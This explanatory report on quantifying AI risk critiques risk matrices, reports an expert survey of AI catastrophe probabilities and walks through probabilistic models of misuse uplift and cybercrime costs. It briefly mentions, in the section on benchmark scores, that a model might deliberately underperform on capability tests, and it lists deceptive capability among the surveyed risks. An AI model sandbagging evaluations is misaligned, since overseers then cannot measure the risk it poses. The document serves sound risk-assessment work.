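Weak consistency alone rules out many designs, because no red cell can share an edge with a green one. Suppose a green cell covers impacts from 0.5 to 0.75, the red cell next to it covers impacts from 0.75 to 1, and both cover probabilities from 0.5 to 0.75. A risk in the green cell with impact 0.74 and probability 0.74 has a higher product of impact and probability (0.55) than a risk in the red cell with impact 0.76 and probability 0.51 (0.39). The same problem arises at every shared edge, because lines of equal risk slope downwards and cell borders are horizontal or vertical.

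A red cell also cannot lie in the bottom row or the left column. Those cells include risks with a probability or an impact close to zero, so some of their risks are smaller than risks in the green corner cell. The three requirements together allow only one pattern for a 3×3 grid with three colours, in which the left column and bottom row are green, the top-right cell is red, and the rest are yellow. In a 4×4 grid, the four cells at the top right are red.

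This is a problem for anyone worried about AI catastrophes, because an unlikely disaster belongs in the bottom row, which is green in a consistent matrix however severe the disaster would be. But the proof assumes that the bottom row extends down to zero probability. If the lowest likelihood level has a floor, such as one in a million per year, and the levels rise by factors of ten, a consistent matrix can have red cells in the bottom row.

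Cox's harshest finding is that risk matrices can be "worse than useless" for risks that become rarer as they become more severe. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) describe Cox's example in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* It uses a matrix with two levels, low and high, on each axis. A risk is rated "low" if both levels are low, "medium" if one is high and "high" if both are high. In the example, each risk's frequency equals a constant minus its severity.

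If severity and frequency always add up to 0.75 and the matrix splits each axis at 0.5, a risk with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35 and rates "low". Its true size, severity times frequency, is 0.14. A risk with severity 0.7 has frequency 0.05 and rates "medium", but its true size is only 0.035. Every "medium" risk is smaller than every "low" one, so using the matrix to compare them would always give the wrong answer, while a coin toss would be right half the time on average. AI harms probably follow a similar pattern, since chatbots make small mistakes every day and disasters are rare.

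*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives an example from Cox in which one fuel leak loses an ounce five times an hour and another loses ten pounds a week. The first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second, but ranks lower on the matrix. The paper argues for replacing ordinal scales entirely with numerical ranges and probability distributions.

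### A test on blood transfusions

Vatanpour and colleagues checked Cox's warning against real data. With Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996, they used a matrix to rate twelve infections that people could catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81 (−1 would be a perfectly reversed ranking). The risks rated "low" ranged in size from 0.003 to 3, a factor of a thousand, which confirms the range compression. But the matrix never rated a smaller risk above a larger one. Such errors appeared only when they added four invented infections, based on a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that people should not abandon matrices "wholesale" but should use them to inform decisions, not to drive them.

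A weakness of the test is that Vatanpour and colleagues compared the matrix with another calculation based on judgement, rather than with a count of deaths or illnesses. They assigned the severity values themselves, from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for HIV. By their calculation, the TT virus, which was common among donors but in the mildest class, was 30 times as large a risk as HIV. The study also does not show whether people who use matrices make better decisions, and Cox had found little rigorous research on that question.

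Vatanpour and colleagues also quote the limitations listed in an international standard on risk assessment. Different raters tend to give quite different results, and low risks cannot be added up to make a medium one. The second limitation is serious for a general-purpose model, which may pose a hundred low risks, each in a different use. As a partial remedy, NIST suggests assessing risks together at the level of the whole organisation when several could occur at once or one could occur repeatedly.

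### What "unlikely" means

People also attach different probabilities to the same word. In a 2009 study of how to communicate uncertainty in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that this happened even when people had guidelines, according to Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009).

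On NIST's scale for attacks, "low" likelihood means that an adversary is "unlikely" to try, and NIST gives no frequency for this. If one assessor takes it to mean one chance in five and another one in a hundred, their estimates of expected deaths will differ by a factor of twenty, even though both recorded "low". NIST's scale for accidents is better because it does give frequencies. But guidelines did not stop people from interpreting words in their own way, so assessors should always write their probability next to the word.

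### Are matrices good enough for sorting?

Risk matrices are quick to use, and Talbot (2018) argues that they make priorities somewhat more consistent, keep workshops on track and start discussions that are sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot concedes that inexperienced or biased users can get misleading ratings. Elsewhere, Talbot objects that critics examine a poorly defined matrix in isolation from its inputs. Talbot compares this to a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose, which does not reflect how people use the drug.

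This is partly true, since real hazards are not random pairs and a team that knows its subject may notice a silly rating. In a comment on the Eight to Late post, Glen Alleman describes a careful version from crewed spaceflight, in which engineers define the five levels of each axis in specific technical terms for each class of risk. But multiplying can still produce a misleading score when every input is correct, as in the example with two scores of 8.

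The software vendor Wolters Kluwer has a different objection, that matrices waste time. A team could map out how accidents might happen and check that the controls against them are adequate and reliable, instead of pondering whether a probability is a 3 or a 4.

If one scenario is clearly both more severe and more likely than another, ordinal levels are enough to identify it as the larger risk, whatever numbers the levels represent. A risk matrix becomes unreliable when one scenario is more severe and the other more likely, as with a pandemic and a run of small overdoses. A developer with eighty scenarios can therefore use a matrix to set aside those that are low on both axes, but it should keep very severe scenarios that are unlikely and estimate their risk numerically.

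### Spreading 100 points over the severity levels

An assessor can give each severity level its own probability instead of choosing a single cell. Saeri and colleagues used their 100-point ratings to collect such estimates from 272 experts in 37 countries. Applying the same idea to death tolls instead of severity levels leads to an exceedance curve, a graph of how often events kill at least a given number of people.

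The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They judged severity only for risks in their own fields, so the number rating each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

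For each of 24 risks, the experts estimated the harm over five years in two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030, on average. These five had the highest mean severity:

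| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapon design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics, or a race that leads to unsafe releases | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

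The first three risks have the same mean severity but different chances of catastrophe. This can happen because the mean is an average of level numbers, as two invented sets of points show:

| | Negligible (1) | Minor (2) | Substantial (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 5 | 15 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 3.5 |
| Risk B | 0 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 3.5 |

Risk A is two and a half times as likely to end in catastrophe, but the extra points at the bottom of the scale cancel this out in the mean. The mean gives the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" no more weight than the step from "negligible" to "minor". Anyone concerned about large death tolls should use the points on the top level instead of the mean.

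Even so, the difference between 21.5 and 16.6 per cent is uncertain, because the intervals overlap. The intervals measure how much the averages might shift with another sample of similar experts, not whether the experts are right.

With pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe fell to 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, and to 7 per cent for competitive dynamics. The chance also stayed above 10 per cent for environmental harm (12 per cent), inequality and unemployment (11 per cent) and power centralisation (11 per cent), and it was at least 5 per cent for every risk.

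The experts considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable to these risks, and information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors across most risks. They assigned most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. When asked to choose their three greatest concerns from all 24 risks, 26.8 per cent of the experts included weapons and cyberattacks, and 23.5 per cent included power centralisation. Overreliance on AI, the risk closest to the medication app, ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity.

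### What a panel's average belief can show

Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the anchors (the examples that define each severity level) could move individual risks across the 10 per cent line. They use that line only to compare the risks, not as an objective threshold. A catastrophe on their scale need not kill anyone, so the result for the 18 risks does not mean each has a 10 per cent chance of killing a million people.

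They also describe the figures as a summary of what the experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. An average of 20 per cent could mean that everyone said 20, or that four-fifths of the panel said 5 and the rest said 80. The experts did disagree most about the extreme outcomes. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. In forecasting tournaments, estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, but the figures are hard to compare because one tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths.

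A reader also cannot combine the 18 results into one probability of catastrophe, because the risks overlap and one disaster could count under several of them. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public summary of the study, has a bolder headline, which is that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe. It adds that most established risk frameworks would class such a probability as intolerable. That conclusion holds only if the probability is roughly correct, which a survey of beliefs cannot establish.

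The study is better evidence about which risks deserve a closer look. Many of the experts, after reading one another's reasons, still gave substantial weight to catastrophe from weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities, so a developer would need a good argument to leave those off its list of risks. However, the developer cannot use 21.5 per cent as the likelihood for its own model, because the experts were estimating the harm from AI as a whole.

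## Estimating expected deaths step by step

To estimate how many deaths its model might cause, a developer needs a risk model that sets out each step from an AI capability to a harm and gives each step a number. The technique comes from probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear power and spaceflight. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1975 US study of reactor safety. The study's analysts broke a reactor accident into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. They drew fault trees, which work back from the accident to its causes, and event trees, which work forward from an initial failure to its possible outcomes.

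AI is a harder subject. A reactor has pumps and valves with known failure rates, but nobody can break a language model into parts like these, and people who misuse it can change their plans. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt the technique in six steps. (This is Steve Barrett of the organisation SaferAI, not the Barrett of the Berkeley guidance.)

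1. Define the scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate these quantities without AI, which gives the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of what the AI model can do, such as test scores.
5. Estimate how much a model with those abilities would change each quantity.
6. Combine the estimates into a total with a range.

Murray and colleagues have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, where they measured harm in dollars. They believe it also suits weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, but make no such claim for bias or job losses.

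### The formula

For each scenario,

expected deaths per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × deaths per success.

The uplift is this product with AI minus the same product without it, added up over all the scenarios. Here is an invented example, in which an unspecified kind of attack kills 200 people whenever it succeeds:

| | Attempts per year | Probability of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths per year |
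|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 | 0.5% | 200 | 20 |
| With AI | 24 | 0.8% | 200 | 38.4 |
| Uplift | | | | 18.4 |

The extra attempts alone would add 4 deaths a year and the higher success rate alone would add 12. Together they add 18.4 rather than 16, because the extra attempts also succeed more often.

The estimate of 38.4 deaths a year is an average over many years, so no single year would have that many. With 24 attempts a year, each with a 0.8 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 17.5 per cent. Nobody dies in more than four years out of five, and a successful attempt kills 200 people.

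### Choosing scenarios and breaking them into steps

Murray and colleagues describe a scenario by its attacker, target and method. For cyberattacks, standard lists of each gave 560 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets, and chose among the rest based on past attacks and how AI could help. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), arrived at nine scenarios after consulting four security experts over several rounds.

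Analysts can split the attempts per year into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. In the example, ten groups might make two attempts each, and AI might draw in two more groups. The split is useful because AI can increase either number without increasing the other.

Estimating the probability of success usually means breaking the attack into more steps. If an attacker has to complete all of them, the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. Suppose attackers get what they need in 20 per cent of attempts, make it work in 10 per cent of those, and use it before anyone stops them in 25 per cent of the attempts that remain. The product is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.5 per cent, the baseline in the table. If AI raises only the second probability, from 10 to 16 per cent, the product becomes 0.8 per cent.

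If any one of several routes is enough, and the attacker can try them all independently, the probability that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ), or 1 − ∏(1 − p).

If an attacker can try two independent routes, with success chances of 30 and 20 per cent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44 per cent. Adding the two chances would give 50 per cent, which double-counts the cases where both would work. An attacker who must commit to one route has a lower chance of success, which averages 25 per cent if attackers choose each route equally often.

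When two routes share a step, the probability of that step belongs outside the formula. Suppose both routes begin with the same step, which works half the time, and each then has a 40 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one route succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 32 per cent. Treating the routes as entirely separate gives 36 per cent, because it counts the shared step as two independent attempts.

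How finely to split the steps is a matter of judgement. Small steps are easier to match with tests of AI ability, and they make it easier to see where a safeguard would help most. But a detailed model omits any method of attack that nobody listed, whereas an expert estimating whether an attacker "gets in" can use records of how often that happens by any method. Murray and colleagues stop splitting once an expert can estimate the step, and drop steps that an attacker could skip.

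### Estimating the baseline

Most of the baseline comes from past frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and an expert in the field then reviews it. Murray and colleagues tested this review by giving a security expert twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three, and suggested 60 per cent for one that the researchers had raised from 50 to 85. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the test involved only one expert, who knew that some values might be false.

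The estimate also depends on which baseline the developer uses. Murray and colleagues compare a world with AI to one with little or none, which measures the effect of AI in general. A developer deciding on one release may want to know what its model would add to the models already available. If those had already raised the deaths in the example from 20 to 35, the new model would add only 3.4. This figure fairly describes what a single release changes, but if every developer reasons this way, the total can keep rising while each release looks minor, so it is best to report both figures.

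Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become scarce as attackers adopt AI in ways that outsiders cannot see. Experiments that compare people with and without access to a model may then be the only way to measure uplift.

### From test scores to uplift

Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for AI models, as indicators of ability. Experiments with people and attacks by hired testers would show more, but they cost more and their results apply only to the model tested. A suitable benchmark contains tasks like those in the scenario and is hard enough that the best models still fail some of them.

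The benchmark score has to be converted into a probability before it goes into the formula. Experts look at a task from the benchmark and imagine a model that can do it reliably, meaning more than nine times out of ten, but can't reliably do anything harder. They estimate the probability that attackers with that model would complete a given step. Their estimates for about five tasks of increasing difficulty form a curve that relates benchmark performance to probability. When a new model comes out, the developer can find its place on the curve without asking the experts again.

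The result also depends on how the developer releases the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the added harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers. It is lower if only approved customers can, and may exceed 1 if the developer publishes the weights, because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. With invented factors of 0.3 for approved customers and 3 for published weights, the uplift of 18.4 deaths would become 5.5 or 55. The factor can therefore affect the result more than any other input, and Anterola and colleagues say their evidence is weakest for this factor.

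### Questioning the experts

Experts asked for probabilities in casual conversation tend to give overconfident answers, and the most senior person in the room may sway the others. Structured methods, such as the anonymous Delphi rounds in the MIT study, are meant to limit both problems. Murray and colleagues use a variant of Delphi called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first makes an estimate alone and gives written reasons for it. The group then discusses the points on which it disagrees most, and each expert makes a second, private estimate. The experts don't have to agree or change their estimates.

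For every quantity, the experts answer four questions in this order:

- What is the lowest plausible value?
- What is the highest?
- What is your best guess?
- How confident are you, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Thinking about the extremes before the best guess makes it harder for experts to settle on one number and then draw a narrow range around it. They also do short exercises that test whether their confidence matches how often they are right. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field in question, and few people do.

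The developer then has to combine the experts' estimates. Suppose three experts put the probability of success at 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent. The median is 1 per cent and the average is 3.7 per cent. If the three are equally credible, the developer should use the average to calculate expected deaths, because it gives weight to the possibility that the most worried expert is right. The median is less affected by a careless answer. Wisakanto and colleagues take the highest estimate after discussion, which here would be 10 per cent. This is cautious, but it is not an expected value.

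For each run of their simulation, Murray and colleagues pick one expert at random and use only that expert's estimates. This keeps together the estimates of an expert who is pessimistic about every step. If they mixed experts within a run, the optimists' and pessimists' estimates would partly cancel out, and the final range would be too narrow.

They also had a language model play five security experts with different backgrounds and averaged its answers. Its estimates rose with the difficulty of the tasks, as they should, and closely followed those of one of two human groups, whose estimates differed from each other. In their companion paper, a human expert checked the AI's uplift estimates for implausible values. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate such AI panels, mentions an earlier study in which AI ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with human ones.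 Jackson and colleagues raise the deeper objection that the method is circular, because the assessor would be asking one AI system how dangerous a similar one is. An AI panel can estimate hundreds of minor quantities with little effort, but people should estimate the few that most affect the result.

### Carrying the ranges through

A single figure such as 38.4 hides how little the developer may know. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure of each of the three ranges in this table:

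| With AI | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Probability of success | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Deaths per success | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| Deaths per year, from simulation | 4.8 | 38.4 | 307 |

Multiplying the three low values gives 1.2 deaths a year, and multiplying the three high values gives 1,229. That range is too wide, since the three guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. A Monte Carlo simulation gives a narrower range by drawing a random value for each quantity, multiplying the values and repeating the process thousands of times. If the errors are independent and each quantity follows a log-normal distribution, so that it is as likely to be double the best guess as half of it, 90 per cent of the results fall between 4.8 and 307 deaths a year.

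The average of the runs is about 85, more than twice the 38.4 that came from multiplying the best guesses. The average is higher because some runs exceed 38.4 by hundreds of deaths, while none can fall below zero. Since "expected deaths" means the average, the developer should report 85 and the range, not 38.4.

To estimate the uplift, the simulation must use the same random draw for any quantity the two worlds share, such as the deaths per success. Suppose the developer knows that AI raises attempts by exactly 20 per cent and the success rate by exactly 60 per cent, but is still as unsure of the baseline as before. The uplift then ranges from 2.3 to 147 deaths a year. If the developer drew the values for the two worlds separately, AI would appear to save lives in more than a third of the runs by chance.

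The simulation also shows that the success rate and the deaths per success deserve more research than the number of attempts. Knowing the number of attempts exactly would narrow the results only from between an eighth and eight times the middle value to between about a seventh and seven times it. Better evidence on either of the other two quantities would narrow the range much more. These ranges reflect uncertainty about each quantity's average, not variation between attacks, so Murray and colleagues advise modelling extreme losses separately.

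### Bands instead of point estimates

Wisakanto and colleagues think that exact probabilities can't be estimated for unprecedented events. In their view, coarse, tenfold likelihood levels help guard against false precision. The assessor still breaks the scenario into steps. In the simplest version, the likelihood is the probability that the AI has a capability, times the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, times the probability that the misuse does harm. The assessor logs the evidence and assumptions behind each level, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong.

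They also search for scenarios more systematically. Assessors go through a list of the system's abilities, its areas of knowledge, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could harm. For each entry, they consider harm from the AI's skill as well as from its mistakes, then trace the steps forwards from the AI and backwards from the harm, as the reactor analysts did with their two kinds of tree.

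Bands are quicker to use and easier to defend than point estimates, but they measure uplift badly. In the example, AI raises the chance of at least one successful attack in a year from 9.5 to 17.5 per cent, which moves the scenario up a level because it crosses the 10 per cent line. A rise from 1.1 to 9.5 per cent would stay within one level, even though it is proportionally much larger. Bands are therefore suitable for a first pass through many scenarios, with ranges used for the few where a developer needs to know how much risk its model adds.

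### Where the estimates go wrong

An estimate includes deaths only from the scenarios in the model. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, conclude that many current methods may in effect give a lower bound. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they favoured kinds of attack that have been common before, though they think this is reasonable for a one-year forecast. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically at all. When the list is incomplete, a low estimate does not show that the risk is low, though a high estimate is still a reason to worry.

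Treating linked steps as independent can cause even larger errors. Suppose an attack has three steps and attackers complete each of them 20 per cent of the time on average. Multiplying gives a 0.8 per cent chance of success. But if one attacker in five is skilled and completes each step 80 per cent of the time, while the rest manage 5 per cent, the average for each step is still 20 per cent and the true probability of success is about 10 per cent. That is nearly thirteen times higher, because whoever completes the first step is probably skilled. AI creates the same kind of link, since a model that helps with one step is likely to help with the others. Asking experts for the probability of each step given success in the earlier ones solves the problem if they take that condition into account. Modelling every link is rarely practical, because the number of pairs rises from ten for five quantities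 to 45 for ten. A Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities influence which, lets the assessor include only the most important links, such as the attacker's skill.

Benchmark scores are weak evidence about harm because they show only that a model can do a task in a test, and attackers also need a motive, money and a poorly defended target. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not as measures of risk. Scores can also be too low, because testers failed to elicit the model's full ability or because the model deliberately underperformed. Murray and colleagues point out that this error would lower the estimates in every scenario at once, so averaging over scenarios would not correct it.

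People also learn from failure. Touzet and colleagues describe a phishing campaign (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords) in which the first hundred failures shape the next attempt. Suppose the success rate in the worked example starts at 0.8 per cent and rises evenly to 4 per cent over the year's 24 attempts. The average is then 2.4 per cent, and the expected deaths triple from 38.4 to 115. Defenders learn too, so a risk model goes out of date as both sides adapt.

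Many models include how AI helps attackers but leave out how it helps defenders. If the same AI also helped the police or a security team stop attacks, lowering the success rate from 0.8 to 0.6 per cent, the uplift would fall from 18.4 deaths to 8.8. At 0.4 per cent, AI would prevent slightly more deaths than it caused.

The medication app from the earlier sections needs the same comparison. Suppose patients ask it a million questions about doses each year, it gets one in a thousand wrong, 5 per cent of the patients who get a wrong answer act on it, and 1 per cent of those die, which makes 0.5 deaths a year. If the same patients would otherwise have guessed or searched the web, and 80 of them a year would have taken an equally dangerous dose, the baseline is 0.8 deaths and the app saves lives on balance. These numbers are invented, but in a case like this, an estimate without a baseline could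 lead the developer to withdraw the app.

The last common error is to compare an annual total with a limit for a single event. A California law, SB 53, defines catastrophic risk partly by incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Each successful attack in the example kills 200 people, which is over that limit, even though the uplift is only 18.4 deaths a year. Conversely, a fault that killed one patient a week would cause 52 deaths a year, but each incident would be far below the limit. Similarly, Anterola and colleagues warn that their baseline for cybercrime, about $500 billion a year worldwide, includes spending on defence and is not comparable with the law's figure of $1 billion in damage from one incident.

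### Does the modelling give false precision?

Because these estimates can go wrong in so many ways, a sceptic can argue that they do more harm than good. Decision-makers may trust "38.4 deaths" more than "a serious risk", though both rest on the same guesses. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge this "quantitative bias" and do not claim that numerical methods are more accurate than verbal ones. Several participants in the workshop doubted that the available data justify detailed models, because extra detail adds assumptions that nobody can check. Nobody can test the totals against experience either, because the disasters have not happened.

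Reporting a range answers only part of this objection. The range of 4.8 to 307 deaths reflects uncertainty about three numbers, assuming that the scenario is right and that no other scenario matters. Accounting for the chance that the risk model itself is wrong would widen the range by an unknown amount.

Touzet and colleagues defend quantification because numbers make risks easier to compare, show which steps AI affects most, and allow people to state their uncertainty and revise it as evidence arrives. Murray and colleagues add that numbers can be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage as before and the damage does not change, someone should review the model. A prediction of "significant" harm is harder to disprove because it is consistent with almost any outcome. They propose publishing predictions before uplift experiments, which would test parts of a risk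 model without waiting for a disaster.

How serious the objection is depends on how the developer uses the estimate. Suppose it can afford only one of two safeguards. The first would return the success rate to 0.5 per cent and prevent 14.4 of the 38.4 deaths. The second would return the number of attempts to 20 and prevent 6.4. The first would still prevent more deaths if each successful attack killed 20 people or 2,000 instead of 200, because an error in that number changes both figures by the same factor.

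An error in the deaths per success does not cancel out when the developer compares its estimate with a fixed limit. If the limit were 50 deaths a year, a tenfold error could determine whether the model passed. Jackson and colleagues suggest that lower bounds and rough estimates may be good enough for setting priorities, but that enforcing a limit may require cautious assumptions and upper bounds. Sometimes the evidence does not justify giving a number. Anterola and colleagues applied the same structure to biological risks and concluded that there was too little evidence to support a limit, but they learned which evidence was missing.

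## What published estimates and recorded incidents show

Few researchers have used a risk model to calculate a total. Ziosi and colleagues found little research on how to measure the risks of the most advanced AI, and some of the work that mentions measures barely explains how they were derived. Most existing totals are for cyberattacks, in dollars, or for epidemics, in probabilities and deaths. Incident databases instead list harm that AI has already done.

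### The cost of cybercrime today

Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year. Earlier estimates ran from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions, and security vendors have a commercial reason to publish large ones. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates and then built their own, mainly from surveys that ask victims what they lost:

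- about $200 billion in losses to individuals, scaled up from a US survey
- about $200 billion in losses and clean-up costs for businesses, scaled up from a UK government survey
- about $100 billion in spending on defence.

The 90 per cent interval for the total runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total includes online fraud as well as hacking, but leaves out stolen intellectual property, interrupted business, and deaths or ill health caused by attacks that disrupt medical care. Nobody can therefore convert it into a number of deaths, although it is probably the best-documented baseline for any serious AI risk.

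### What public access to one model might add

Anterola and colleagues started from the $500 billion and estimated that Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it through the company's servers. They divided cybercrime into ten kinds of attack and applied the formula from the previous section to each. For phishing that steals passwords, they assumed 80 million attempts a year, of which 10 per cent succeed and cost $10,000 each, or $80 billion in all. They then assumed that AI adds 20 per cent more attempts, or 16 million, and that 12 per cent of these succeed, which adds 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion of harm.

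| Kind of attacker | Harm without AI | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skill and medium-skill criminals (phishing, invoice fraud, common malware, ransomware against small firms) | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Skilled groups that break into large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Elite and state-level attackers | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

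Existing criminals gain nothing from AI in this calculation, because the higher success rate applies only to the extra attempts. If it applied to all 96 million phishing attempts, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion.

Anterola and colleagues assumed nearly every input except the $500 billion, and they call these assumptions priors. They chose the numbers of attempts, success rates and costs so that the ten rows would add up to $500 billion, and they say the large share for low-skill crime is a modelling choice rather than a finding. They used single values throughout and ran no simulation, so the $67.9 billion has no proper uncertainty range of its own.

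One input comes from a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute had models attack a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. Mythos Preview finished the attack in six out of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two, while no earlier model had finished it. Anterola and colleagues therefore assumed that 60 per cent of the extra attacks by skilled groups would succeed. But when they multiplied the estimated chances of success at each step of such an attack, most of them taken from an expert study, they got 8.4 per cent, and they do not resolve the discrepancy.

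The next table varies one assumption at a time. The fourth row is recalculated from their figures, and the other rows are their own results.

| Assumption changed | Harm added per year |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| Baseline of $100 billion, or of $1 trillion | $13.6 billion, or $135.8 billion |
| The model never completes the simulated attack | $49.9 billion |
| Skilled groups succeed 8.4% of the time, not 60% | $52.4 billion |
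| Defensive AI cancels half of the harm from the first group of criminals | $43.1 billion |
| Defensive AI cancels all of it | About $18.25 billion |
| The developer publishes the weights | $135.8 billion |
| Only vetted customers have access | $0.32 billion |

A model that failed the simulated attack every time would still add $49.9 billion, nearly three-quarters of the headline figure. A developer can therefore learn little from that figure about how much more dangerous one model is than another.

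Anterola and colleagues make a strong claim for only one result, which is that public access adds more than $1 billion of harm a year. Even at the lowest baseline, and with defensive AI cancelling all the harm from low-skill and medium-skill crime, about $3.7 billion remains. However, $1 billion is a low threshold. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 0.2 per cent rise in cybercrime would reach it, so almost any model that helps criminals more than it helps their victims would exceed it. The more important question is whether AI does help criminals more on balance. The $67.9 billion estimate cannot be used to answer that, because Anterola and colleagues set the benefit to defenders at zero. The low figure for vetted customers is weaker still, because it depends on assumed exposure factors, as small as 0.001 for the least skilled attackers, for which they cite no evidence.

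### What security experts expect

Some of those numbers come from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, an expert study that covers nine attack scenarios and measures harm as expected losses per year. The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. They rated only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. That scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each expert, so the researchers relied on experts simulated by a language model for the other eight.

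In seven of the nine scenarios, access to the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected losses, with the largest increase for phishing. The estimates fell for espionage by the most capable attackers and for ransomware against large firms. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that current AI would hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded the highest losses and lowered the average. The decrease is therefore poor evidence that AI makes espionage less damaging.

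The results for the eight scenarios rated only by simulated experts may well be too low. In the one scenario that human experts also rated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack were up to 70 per cent lower. When the model multiplied these estimates together, the human experts' answers produced a much larger increase in risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The human answers had faults too. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

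*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (July 2026), from the non-profit research organisation GovAI, covers only self-spreading malware like WannaCry, which by high estimates did $10 billion of damage in 2017. GovAI asked a small group of security experts and skilled forecasters to suppose that AI had made the key hacking skill widely available. Under that assumption, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their expected damages rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These estimates assume that AI provides the skill and are not a forecast that it will.

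### Why one paper gives no number for biological attacks

Anterola and colleagues give no total for biological attacks. In cybercrime, people can observe how often attackers try, how often they succeed and what the attacks cost, so a wrong estimate will eventually conflict with the data. Sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare in modern times for anyone to observe these quantities. Experts can still estimate them, but nobody can check the estimates against real cases.

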